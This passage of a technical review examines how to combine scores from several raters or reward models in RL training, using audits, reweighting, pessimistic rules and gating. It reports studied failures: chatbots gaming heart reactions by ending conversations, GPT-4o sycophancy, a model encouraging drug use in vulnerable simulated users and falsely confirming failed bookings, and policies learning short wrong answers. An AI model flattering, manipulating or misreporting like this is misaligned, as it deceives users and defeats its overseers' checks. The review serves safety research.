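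Majority voting doesn't always fail this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority-vote rewards can replace checking against known answers, and describes the conditions for success as unsettled. A panel of separate raters is also better protected than a policy that votes on its own work, because the policy can't change the raters' scores at will.

### Why more training makes it worse

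Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a capable learner can't escape a misleading combined score by learning longer. Their argument uses regret, the total value lost compared with always taking the best action. Suppose the action with the highest combined score is worse than the truly best action by Δ. A standard learning algorithm gradually stops choosing actions with lower combined scores. Over T rounds, it chooses them at most about √(T ln T) times, up to a constant. In all the other rounds it takes the misleading action and loses Δ, so

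true regret ≥ T × Δ − constant × √(T ln T)

The first term grows much faster than the second, so the average loss per round approaches Δ. In the constructed example, Δ is 4, the difference in quality between A and B. A better learner reaches that loss sooner. Drifted weights also make the learner reach it sooner, because B's larger lead makes B easier to identify as the highest-scoring response.

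An experiment tested this with ten raters and ten possible actions, varying the share of biased raters. Dawid–Skene estimation outperformed the other methods when 20% of raters were biased. At 40% it began to choose worse actions, and at 60% its regret grew linearly. At 80% it did no better than the plain mean. The median also fails when more than 50% of raters are biased.

### Reweighting the raters after an outside check

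Their remedy judges raters against occasional outside checks instead of against each other. After a check, each rater's weight changes by

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × error)

where the error is the distance between the rater's score and the check's, and η sets how fast trust changes. The weights are then rescaled so that they sum to one. Between checks, the policy trains on the weighted mean.

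In one task, an agent in a small grid world should reach a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava worth −50. One square contains candy, whose true value is −0.1. Eighty percent of the raters score the candy at +10 and the lava at only −1. The outside check covers only the lava and returns −50 when the agent steps into it.

Suppose there are ten raters with equal weights and η = 0.1. On a lava check, the eight flattering raters have an error of 49, so their weights are multiplied by e^(−4.9), or 0.0074. Their combined weight falls from 0.8 to 0.006, while that of the two honest raters stays at 0.2. After rescaling, the flattering raters have about 3% of the total weight. The combined score for the candy falls from 7.98 to 0.19, and a second lava check brings it to its true value of −0.1. With η = 0.5, the paper's value for this task, one check leaves the flattering raters with less than a billionth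 of the weight.

Smaller errors take longer to expose. If flattering raters are off by one point more than honest ones on each check, and η is 0.1, their share of the weight takes about 60 checks to fall from 80% to 1%. The size of their initial majority matters much less, since starting from 99% adds only about 32 checks.

In the experiments, the agents trained on the mean and median scores went for the candy, while the agent trained on reweighted scores learned to reach the goal safely. Reweighting also worked in the ten-action task with 80% biased raters, and it did little harm when all raters were honest.

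The update has some awkward properties that a developer should know about:

- It depends on the units of the scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling η.
- It punishes harmless offsets, which should therefore come out first.
- It never stops separating the raters. With η = 0.5, if one accurate rater has an average error of 1.0 and another 1.1, the first has 148 times the weight after 100 checks, and the benefit of averaging the two is gone.
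- It doesn't forgive. A rater that becomes accurate stops losing ground but doesn't regain any unless the others make mistakes.

Basing the weights on each rater's average error over recent checks would fix the last two problems. A separate alarm for large errors is also useful. The paper reports that all the weights go to zero when every rater is biased, but rescaling the weights makes that impossible. The panel would instead follow whichever rater erred least.

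### What the checks have to cover

The lava check works only because the raters who overrate the candy also underrate the danger of the lava. If the eight raters scored the lava correctly and inflated only the candy, their error on every lava check would be zero. They would keep 80% of the weight, and the candy would keep its score of 7.98, however many checks the developer ran.

Checks are also possible only when the policy produces the behavior in question. The mean score for lava is −10.8 even with the biased raters, so an agent soon learns to avoid it. Most of the informative checks must therefore come from early exploration.

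Ghasemi and Crowley prove a theorem about raters who adapt to avoid losing influence. If a check's typical error is σ, a rater whose average bias exceeds 2σ has larger errors than an honest one and loses weight. This is because the biased rater's expected distance from the check is at least its bias minus σ, which exceeds σ, while an honest rater's is σ. But the theorem requires a check that estimates true quality without bias, and a check that covers only lava doesn't. A bias of 2σ may also be enough to do harm. In the constructed example, C is better than B by only one point, so if σ were 1, a rater could reverse their order while staying within the limit.

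A biased check can speed up the drift. Suppose the check is a language-model judge, and the flattery misleads it into giving B an 8. The flattering raters then have an error of 2, and the first accurate rater has an error of 6. With η = 0.1, ten such checks increase each flattering rater's weight 55-fold relative to the accurate rater's.

The paper's most impressive result is on its second task, Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot should move forward. Eight of ten raters penalized movement. The agent trained on the mean of all ten scores stood still, while the agent trained on reweighted scores learned to hop about as well as one trained on the true reward. The text describes the outside check as a simple test of forward progress, but the list of settings gives it as the true reward itself, available on 10% of the 50,000 training steps. The result therefore shows that the update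 works when the checks are right, but is little evidence that it works with simple, partial ones.

### Raters who flatter only on some subjects

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) makes trust depend on the subject, so that a rater can be trusted on arithmetic but not on politics. For each rater, the method learns a formula that predicts how likely the rater is to be reliable from a list of features describing the situation. Only outside checks, called audits, update the formulas.

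Audits are necessary if honest raters may be a minority on some subject, since the scores alone can't show who is honest.

The simulation had two honest raters, three who were honest in half of the situations and reversed the reward in the other half, and five who gave nearly everything full marks. The median did worse than the mean. With audits, the method's total regret levelled off at around 100. The method failed to learn which raters to trust when it audited fewer than about 1% of rounds. Its performance improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5% (250 audits over 5,000 rounds) and gained little after that.

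That rate probably won't carry over to language models. The simulation had only 20 features and a simple dividing line between situations where a rater was honest and those where it wasn't. The theory also assumes that each audit is more likely than not to classify a rater correctly. But a rater who gives everything full marks passes every audit of a good response, so once the policy mostly behaves well, most audits classify that rater wrongly.

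The paper shows that trusting a biased rater leaves a lasting error in what the policy learns, while ignoring an honest one only increases the amount of data needed. This is a reason for caution about restoring trust, although on a small panel the ignored rater may be the only one who knows the subject.

### What the minimum would do in these tasks

Neither paper tested the worst-case rule, but its results in the grid world and Hopper can be calculated. In the grid world, the honest raters give the candy −0.1 and the others give it +10, so the minimum is −0.1. For lava, the minimum is −50. If everyone scores the remaining squares honestly, the minimum equals the true reward everywhere, so the rule solves the task without any checks, even with only one honest rater.

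Taking the minimum score fails in Hopper. Honest raters give the forward speed v plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. The other eight raters are biased and give −v. At a speed of 2, the honest score is about 3 and the biased score is −2, so the minimum is −2. When the robot stands still, the honest score is 1 and the biased score is 0, so the minimum is 0. A policy trained on the minimum would therefore stand still, just like one trained on the mean. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't help either, because the raters disagree more as the robot moves faster.

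The biased raters overrate the wrong behavior in the first task and underrate the right behavior in the second. Checks that measure true quality can correct both errors, and would do so quickly in Hopper. The biased raters there are off by at least 1 point even when the robot stands still, so with the paper's η of 0.05, their share of the weight would fall from 80% to 1% within about 120 checks, or 1,200 training steps.

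### What audits cost

Audits are affordable if the developer is looking for a large difference between raters. Suppose a careful rater accepts 20% of wrong answers and a lenient one accepts 75%, and either description is equally likely to fit a particular rater. Each time an audit finds that the rater accepted a wrong answer, the odds that it is lenient are multiplied by 0.75/0.20 = 3.75. Each time it rejected one, they are multiplied by 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31. For a lenient rater, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

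0.75 × ln 3.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.31 ≈ 0.70

per wrong answer. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 4.6, so it takes about 7 wrong answers to reach them. Clearing a careful rater to the same standard also takes about 7.

The auditor first has to find those wrong answers. If 7.5% of the policy's outputs are wrong, finding 7 of them takes roughly 90 random audits on average, and an unlucky sample will need more. But each audit tests every rater who scored that output, so a larger panel needs hardly any more audits.

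Harder cases need many more audits. Distinguishing a rater that accepts 30% of wrong answers from one that accepts 20% takes at least 160 wrong answers, or more than 2,000 random audits. If the raters differ only on a subject that makes up 2% of prompts, and the error rate there is also 7.5%, even the easy case takes about 4,500 random audits. Drawing all the audits from that subject brings the number back down to 90.

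Choosing outputs that are more likely to be wrong reduces the number of audits needed even further. If half of the selected outputs are wrong, 14 audits are enough. But the selection must not depend on the verdict of the rater under test. If an auditor checks only answers the rater accepted, every wrong answer in the sample will be one the rater accepted, whether the rater is careful or lenient.

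Audits also need to find a loophole before the policy learns to exploit it, which matters more than finding every rare example of it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a policy against a judge deliberately built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around it. The policy was exploiting this by step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Auditing a random 5% of outputs would have caught about 15 of them, and auditing 1% would have caught about 3. Another policy, which wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples, never learned to exploit the same judge.

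### Training on users' reactions

User feedback is the flattering rater that developers are most tempted to trust, because it costs little and comes from the people the product is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of giving it more weight. The team at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a heart reaction, which about 0.1% of replies do. They then trained three versions of a chatbot and tested them on live users. All three versions had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but each had a different weight on predicted hearts.

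| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbots learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the third version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

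The heart model had looked very reliable beforehand because its average score across ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from live users. But those chatbots had not been trained on its scores, so training had not pushed them to exploit its errors. The heart model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, which a correlation with hearts doesn't measure. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores.

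OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows how hard this shift is to catch before release. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. The user trials tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and that feedback was also one of the new training signals. A model trained to please users will tend to do well when tested on whether it pleases them, so the trials were not much of an outside check, and the expert testers were a better one.

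The people deciding on OpenAI's release trusted a signal more because similar signals supported it. This was not the automatic loop, since OpenAI set its signal weights itself and doesn't describe estimating them from agreement. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but a satisfied user may still be misinformed.

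In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later project at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a social chat model whose main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They considered user reactions too noisy for that role and ended up using only two, continued conversation and thumbs-up, to help select training examples. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviors over different periods, so that developers can see which one a policy is exploiting and penalize it.

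An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from the conversation and encouraged the behavior, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Any single trust weight for user feedback would look justified here, and an auditor sampling at random would encounter one of these users in every 50 conversations on average.

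Outside checks helped only partly. In a flight-booking task, the booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had worked. A second language model was then used to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model often missed. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's results on standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no worse on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

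The experiment shows that an audit has to include the kinds of users and prompts on which the policy could gain by flattering. It doesn't show how often manipulation happens in real products, because the users were simulated and the situations were chosen to invite it.

### Warning signs

Several measurements can reveal drift during training. When one looks wrong, the safest step is to freeze the trust weights and audit recent responses before continuing.

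- **The combined score rises faster than audited quality.** This gap should be measured on the policy's own current responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged it for all 25,600 samples in each training run and found that its reward stayed slightly below true accuracy throughout, so drift is not inevitable. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* subtracts the error rate at the start of training, so that a judge's existing mistakes don't count as exploitation.
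- **Raters agree more, but audits find no improvement.** When *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a model on majority votes, the share of samples giving the most common answer rose much faster than under training on true labels.
- **Weight moves toward the raters with the highest average scores.** A developer can check this without any audits by correlating the trust weights with each rater's average score over time.
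- **Reward models trained on different data move apart.** Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the previous one using two such models. For version 12, one model preferred the new version 70.7% of the time and the other only 43.7%. Among users who engaged with the chatbot at all, engagement then fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as suspect, a threshold that rests largely on this one failure.
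- **A phrase or format suddenly becomes common.** The use of emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12, much as "bye" did in the earlier Meta experiment.
- **Raters do badly on the newest responses.** One of Nie and colleagues' reward models was right on 61% of interactive-chat comparisons from its own training period, but on only 50% of the next batch, no better than guessing. Trust based on old responses can therefore expire within weeks.

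## Direct comparisons, and rules that combine caution with learned weights

To compare pessimistic rules fairly with learned weights, a developer would train the same policy on the same raters under each rule and measure the results with an outside check. Almost nobody has done this, and most training experiments compare rules within one family. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean with pessimistic rules. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a small policy on five reward models, combining their scores in three ways, including the minimum. Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust-PBRL with other treatments of unreliable raters, but not with a minimum or an uncertainty penalty. Afrin and Shihab compared both families in their audit on school mathematics, but they only used the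 rules to select among existing answers, and the differences between rules were too small to draw conclusions from.

The rest of the evidence is less direct. Two studies compare cautious rules with learned reliability weights but don't train a policy, and several others propose rules that combine the two approaches.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, ran the closest direct test. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. The goal was to use these verdicts to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, and by their labels, precision ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%.

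The judges were lenient. They typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Ordinary accuracy barely reflects this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%), but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

| Method | Error in estimated precision (percentage points) |
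|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after data repair | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after data repair | 2.8 |
| Regression that learns each judge's error rates | 1.2 |

The repair reduced missing or unreadable verdicts from 9.7% of the total to 3.5%. The majority vote depended heavily on the repair, while the veto hardly did.

The four-judge veto is a milder version of the worst-case rule, under which a single judge could reject a piece of feedback. All 14 judges correctly accepted only about 58% of the valid feedback, so the worst-case rule might have rejected up to 42% of it, though some of that 42% may just be missing verdicts. The rule would still have accepted about a quarter of the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted that same quarter.

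The regression predicts how often judge j accepts the feedback of model i:

acceptance rate = gᵢ × aⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − rⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the model's precision, aⱼ is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and rⱼ is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. The first term counts valid feedback that the judge accepts and the second counts invalid feedback that slips through. Suppose a model's precision is 90% and a judge has a = 0.96 and r = 0.25. The judge then accepts 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 93.9% of the feedback, which overstates the precision by almost 4 points. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo this:

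g = (acceptance rate − (1 − r)) / (a + r − 1) = (0.939 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.90

The correction magnifies errors because its denominator is small. With this judge, an error of one point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by almost 5 points, so it helps to fit all 14 judges together.

The acceptance rates alone can't determine the error rates, because shifting or stretching every model's precision and adjusting the judges' rates to compensate gives the same predictions, as long as all the numbers stay between 0 and 1. Without human labels, the regression was off by 15.8 points, worse than the majority vote. Labels for one model's feedback were enough to match the best veto, since they show directly how often each judge errs. With two or more labeled models, the regression beat the veto.

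The table makes the regression look somewhat better than it is. Each test uses five of the six labeled models for calibration and leaves only one to predict, so the regression's 1.2 is an average of six errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The regression still beats guessing that each model is exactly as good as the average of the other five, which would have given an average error of 2.3 points.

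Jain and colleagues also used human labels to choose the veto's threshold of four. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using labels and provides little evidence about a pessimistic rule that a developer sets without labels.

Training needs good verdicts on individual responses, and an accurate estimate of overall precision doesn't guarantee them. The veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback. Out of 1,000 typical pieces, it would wrongly reject 42 and wrongly accept 52. These errors nearly cancel in the estimate of precision, but 42 of the 65 pieces it rejects would be valid, so a policy trained to avoid rejection would often learn to avoid valid feedback.

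The learned error rates could be used in training to weight the judges' votes. If 14 independent judges each accept valid feedback with probability a = 0.96 and reject invalid feedback with probability r = 0.25, each acceptance multiplies the odds that feedback is valid by 0.96/0.75 = 1.28, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. If 92.5% of feedback is valid before judging, a piece has an 86% chance of being valid after two rejections, 43% after three and 9% after four. The best weighted vote therefore rejects feedback when at least three judges reject it. When raters are this lenient, learning their error rates gives much the same rule as caution does, although correlated errors would change the exact threshold.

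### Malicious raters

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies an open network that pays participants to write and score responses, so some raters have a reason to cheat. Five small scoring models rated 2,000 answers and summaries by their similarity to a reference text. The study used word overlap between each response and its reference as a proxy for true quality.

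With no attackers, the mean score correlated with quality at 0.581, the median at 0.748, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, at 0.725. The mean did badly because one rater's scores correlated negatively with quality (−0.487). The best single rater reached 0.754, slightly better than the median. The comparison did not include learned trust.

The team then simulated 5,000 rounds for each combination of attack and rule, with three of the five raters scoring each response. This table shows how much the average payment for responses changed when four of the five raters were malicious. A perfectly robust rule would show no change.

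| Attack | Mean | Median | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large distortions | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Scores too low | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Scores too high | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median reduced the effect of scattered errors but increased the effect of coordinated ones, because every group of three raters contained at least two attackers. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, since dropping the top and bottom of three scores leaves the middle one. Average payment also understates noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

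Learned trust did almost exactly as well as the plain mean, and the update formula explains why:

new weight = old weight × (1 + η(0.5 − d))

where η is a learning rate and d is the rater's distance from the consensus as a fraction of the 10-point scale. A rater gains trust unless it is more than 5 points away. Even the rater whose scores ran against quality was only 2.1 points away on average, so it would usually have gained trust as well. Tian and colleagues note that weights can rise in this way until they reach their upper limit, and equal weights are just a plain mean.

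This result reflects the poorly chosen threshold more than the merits of learned trust. The other four raters were about 1 point from the consensus on average, so a threshold of 1.5 points would have separated them from the bad one. It wouldn't have helped against four attackers acting together, because they would have set the consensus. Defending against them requires updating trust from outside checks, and the paper suggests occasional tasks with stronger supervision.

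### A cautious median for raters who misreport

Raters may also misreport their preferences to steer the policy toward what they want. Suppose response A is worth 5 to each of two raters, while B is worth 7 to the first and 2 to the second. Both the mean and the minimum favor A. If the first rater claims that A is worth 1, both rules switch to B, and the first rater gains 2 points by lying.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this weakness affects two published methods, one that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off rater and one that maximizes a pessimistic estimate of average satisfaction. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the second method's policy almost arbitrarily bad.

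Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as its length. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that makes the rater's choices most probable.) It works in three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, allowing every combination of values within the margins.
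3. Score each possible policy by the least favorable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three raters put weights of 1, 3 and 8 on brevity. The mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the third rater claims a weight of 80, the mean rises to 28, but the median stays at 3. If each estimate could be off by as much as 1, the median could be anywhere from 2 to 4. The method uses 2 for a policy that makes responses briefer than some neutral length and 4 for one that makes them longer, so uncertainty lowers the policy's score in both cases.

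With high probability, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + ln(k/δ))/n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons per rater, and δ the chance that the bound fails. κ is larger when the rater's comparisons say little about some of the policies that training could produce. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the possible gain.

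The price is a loss in average satisfaction. Compared with the best policy, the loss is at most

constant × √(d ln(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + ln(k/δ))/n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term exists because the median of the raters' preferences can differ from their mean, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. If we ignore the constants and κ*, the two terms are about equal when n = k³. Ten raters would then need about 1,000 comparisons each, and 100 raters would need a million each. The factor k stays in the bound even when all raters want the same thing. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

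Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. Their median avoids this result by leaving a small incentive to misreport and by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature independently. That is a strong assumption, because shortening a response often means leaving out something useful.

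The guarantee also concerns whether raters report their preferences honestly, not whether their ratings are accurate. If most raters sincerely like flattery, the median will reflect that preference. The results are theoretical, so it is not yet known how well the method would work on a language model.

### Credit for side goals only after the main one

Developers often combine rewards for different goals, such as a correct answer and a short one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show that averaging such rewards can destroy performance on the main goal even when each reward is accurate. Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), uses

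combined reward = main × (1 + c × side) / (1 + c)

where both rewards are 0 or 1 and c sets the bonus for the side goal. The experiments used c = 1.

| Response | Mean | Minimum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither the minimum nor TAG rewards a short wrong answer. They differ on a correct but long answer, which gets no reward under the minimum.

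The paper tests the minimum under the same training as TAG. It trains two sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics with one of two side rewards, either for responses under 200 tokens or for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems that the policy solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Short, 1.7B | Short, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
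|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% side goal | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the reward for short responses, the minimum did as badly as the mean, and under both the policy learned to guess an answer in about nine tokens. To see how this can happen, suppose the policy can either work a problem out, with a long response that is right 60% of the time, or guess, with a short response that is right 20% of the time.

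| Strategy | Mean | Minimum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it out | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Guess | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only TAG makes working the problem out the better strategy, and only if the bonus isn't too large. At c = 3, guessing earns more (0.20) than working it out (0.15). The paper proves that TAG favors the main goal for any positive c, but its model assumes that both strategies achieve both goals at once equally often. A developer whose policy can guess well should keep c small.

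When responses almost never meet both goals, the minimum gives almost no training signal. With the reward for negative answers, every response to about 95% of the problems earned zero, so those problems provided nothing to learn from. The smaller model still improved somewhat on its starting score of 0.140. The larger one learned to give negative answers 76% of the time, and its score fell below its starting value.

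A small fixed weight on the side goal was also unreliable, partly because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. When a group contains no correct answer, as often happens on hard problems, a short wrong answer gets the same training signal no matter how small the weight is.

On the larger model, TAG made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did, but its caution modestly lowered pass@4, by about 5 points. On programming problems with a reward for speed, the larger model scored 0.595 with TAG, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.350 with the mean. Its programs ran about 11% faster when it was trained with TAG than when it was trained on correctness alone.

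TAG also chooses the main reward automatically. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps, measures how far each copy has moved from the original, and treats the reward that caused the least movement as the most trustworthy. The rationale is that an exploitable reward pulls the model into strange behavior. This method picked correctness in every test, and the side rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did.

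However, little movement is weak evidence that a rater is reliable. A rater that gives every response full marks provides no training signal, so the copy wouldn't move at all. TAG would then choose that rater, and the gate would always be open. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. A developer who already knows which reward matters most should name it and use the gate without the automatic choice.

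The gate itself could be useful with flattering raters. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding heart reactions only when a reply is also helpful, and TAG is a tested version of that idea.

### Weights that favor neglected rewards

Another group of methods changes the weights during training based on which rewards are doing badly. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the policy had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

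Their method, AMRP, weights each reward in proportion to the product of three factors. The first is larger when the reward's average is below that of the others, the second when its values vary a lot, and the third when it has stopped improving. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Weighting | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
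| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight on the lowest rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| More weight on the fastest-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP was the only method here that improved accuracy over the starting model. But its average across accuracy, format and length was the lowest of any trained policy, so it looks best only because accuracy matters more than the other two. The size of the gain also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, equal weights already reached 54.3% accuracy, and AMRP reached 57.8%. In open-ended conversation, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together, AMRP raised the average score only from 78.9 to 79.5.

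*JudgePanel* (2026) uses a similar method to train a judge. It sets a target for each reward, gives more weight to those furthest below target, and keeps every weight within fixed limits. This did better than fixed weights in its experiments.

These methods act like a softened worst-case rule applied to each reward's average instead of to each response. They learn which rewards the policy is neglecting, not which raters are right. In the constructed example with five raters, AMRP's first factor alone would give the strict rater 37% of the weight and each flattering rater 8%. Response A would then win with a score of 4.3, against 3.5 for both B and C, but only because the flattering raters score highest on average. If the policy learned to give definite answers like A, the strict rater's scores would fall further behind and its weight would grow. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP doesn't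 check whether the rewards are valid.

### Caution about the weights themselves

Learned weights are estimates, and a cautious rule could account for their uncertainty. The closest tested method instead adjusts weights for a judge's uncertainty about each verdict. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model check a response against a list of yes-or-no criteria, asking about each criterion in six wordings. A verdict gets full weight if all six answers agree and less if they don't.

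To decide how much less, the method uses about 2,000 judgments with known answers. The weight is roughly the share of those judgments that were at least as far from the right answer as the new verdict is from unanimity. For example, a five-to-one verdict is 1/6 away from unanimity, so if 15% of the known judgments were at least 1/6 off, its weight is about 0.15. Pan and colleagues prove that if the new cases resemble the known ones, a correct verdict has at most a 15% chance of getting a weight of 0.15 or less, and likewise for any other value. The method chose the preferred response more accurately than equal weights did, and using it for GRPO training also produced better policies.

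It has two weaknesses as a training target. A judge that is wrong in the same way under all six wordings still gets full weight. The method can also reward vagueness. A response that clearly passes four criteria and clearly fails a fifth scores 4/5 = 0.80. If vaguer wording makes the failure hard to judge, so that the fifth verdict is still "no" but has a weight of only 0.15, the score rises to 4/4.15 = 0.96, whereas an uncertainty penalty would have lowered it.

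A penalty on uncertainty about the trust weights would address a different problem, that of not knowing which rater to believe. What follows is a proposal, and none of these studies tests it. Let w be the estimated weights, r the raters' scores and S the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights. The rule would be

combined score = wᵀr − c√(rᵀSr)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The weights always sum to one, so when all raters give the same score, errors in the weights don't matter and the penalty is zero. The penalty is largest when raters disagree and the developer doesn't know whom to trust. If the weights are equal and equally uncertain, the rule reduces to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. As outside checks accumulate, S shrinks and the rule approaches an ordinary weighted mean. Yan and colleagues' mixture of a trusted score with the worst case needs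 a balance set by hand, whereas this rule would take it from the evidence about the raters.

In a simpler version that doesn't need S, the developer draws many random samples, with replacement, from the audited responses, estimates a set of weights from each sample, and scores every response by its lowest weighted mean across these sets. Suppose three sets of weights seem plausible for the constructed example: the good weights, equal weights and the drifted ones.

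| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Equal | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Drifted | 5.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Lowest | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The rule picks the useful response A by 2 points, even though the right weights are unknown. The ordinary minimum picks the vague response C because it allows for the possibility that the strict rater should get all the weight. If the audits did not rule out weights of 60% on the strict rater and 10% on each of the others, A's lowest score would fall to 3.1 and this rule would pick C too. More audits would help rule such weights in or out.

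This rule still can't correct an error that all raters share. The weights will also look much more certain than they are if the audits include no flattering responses.
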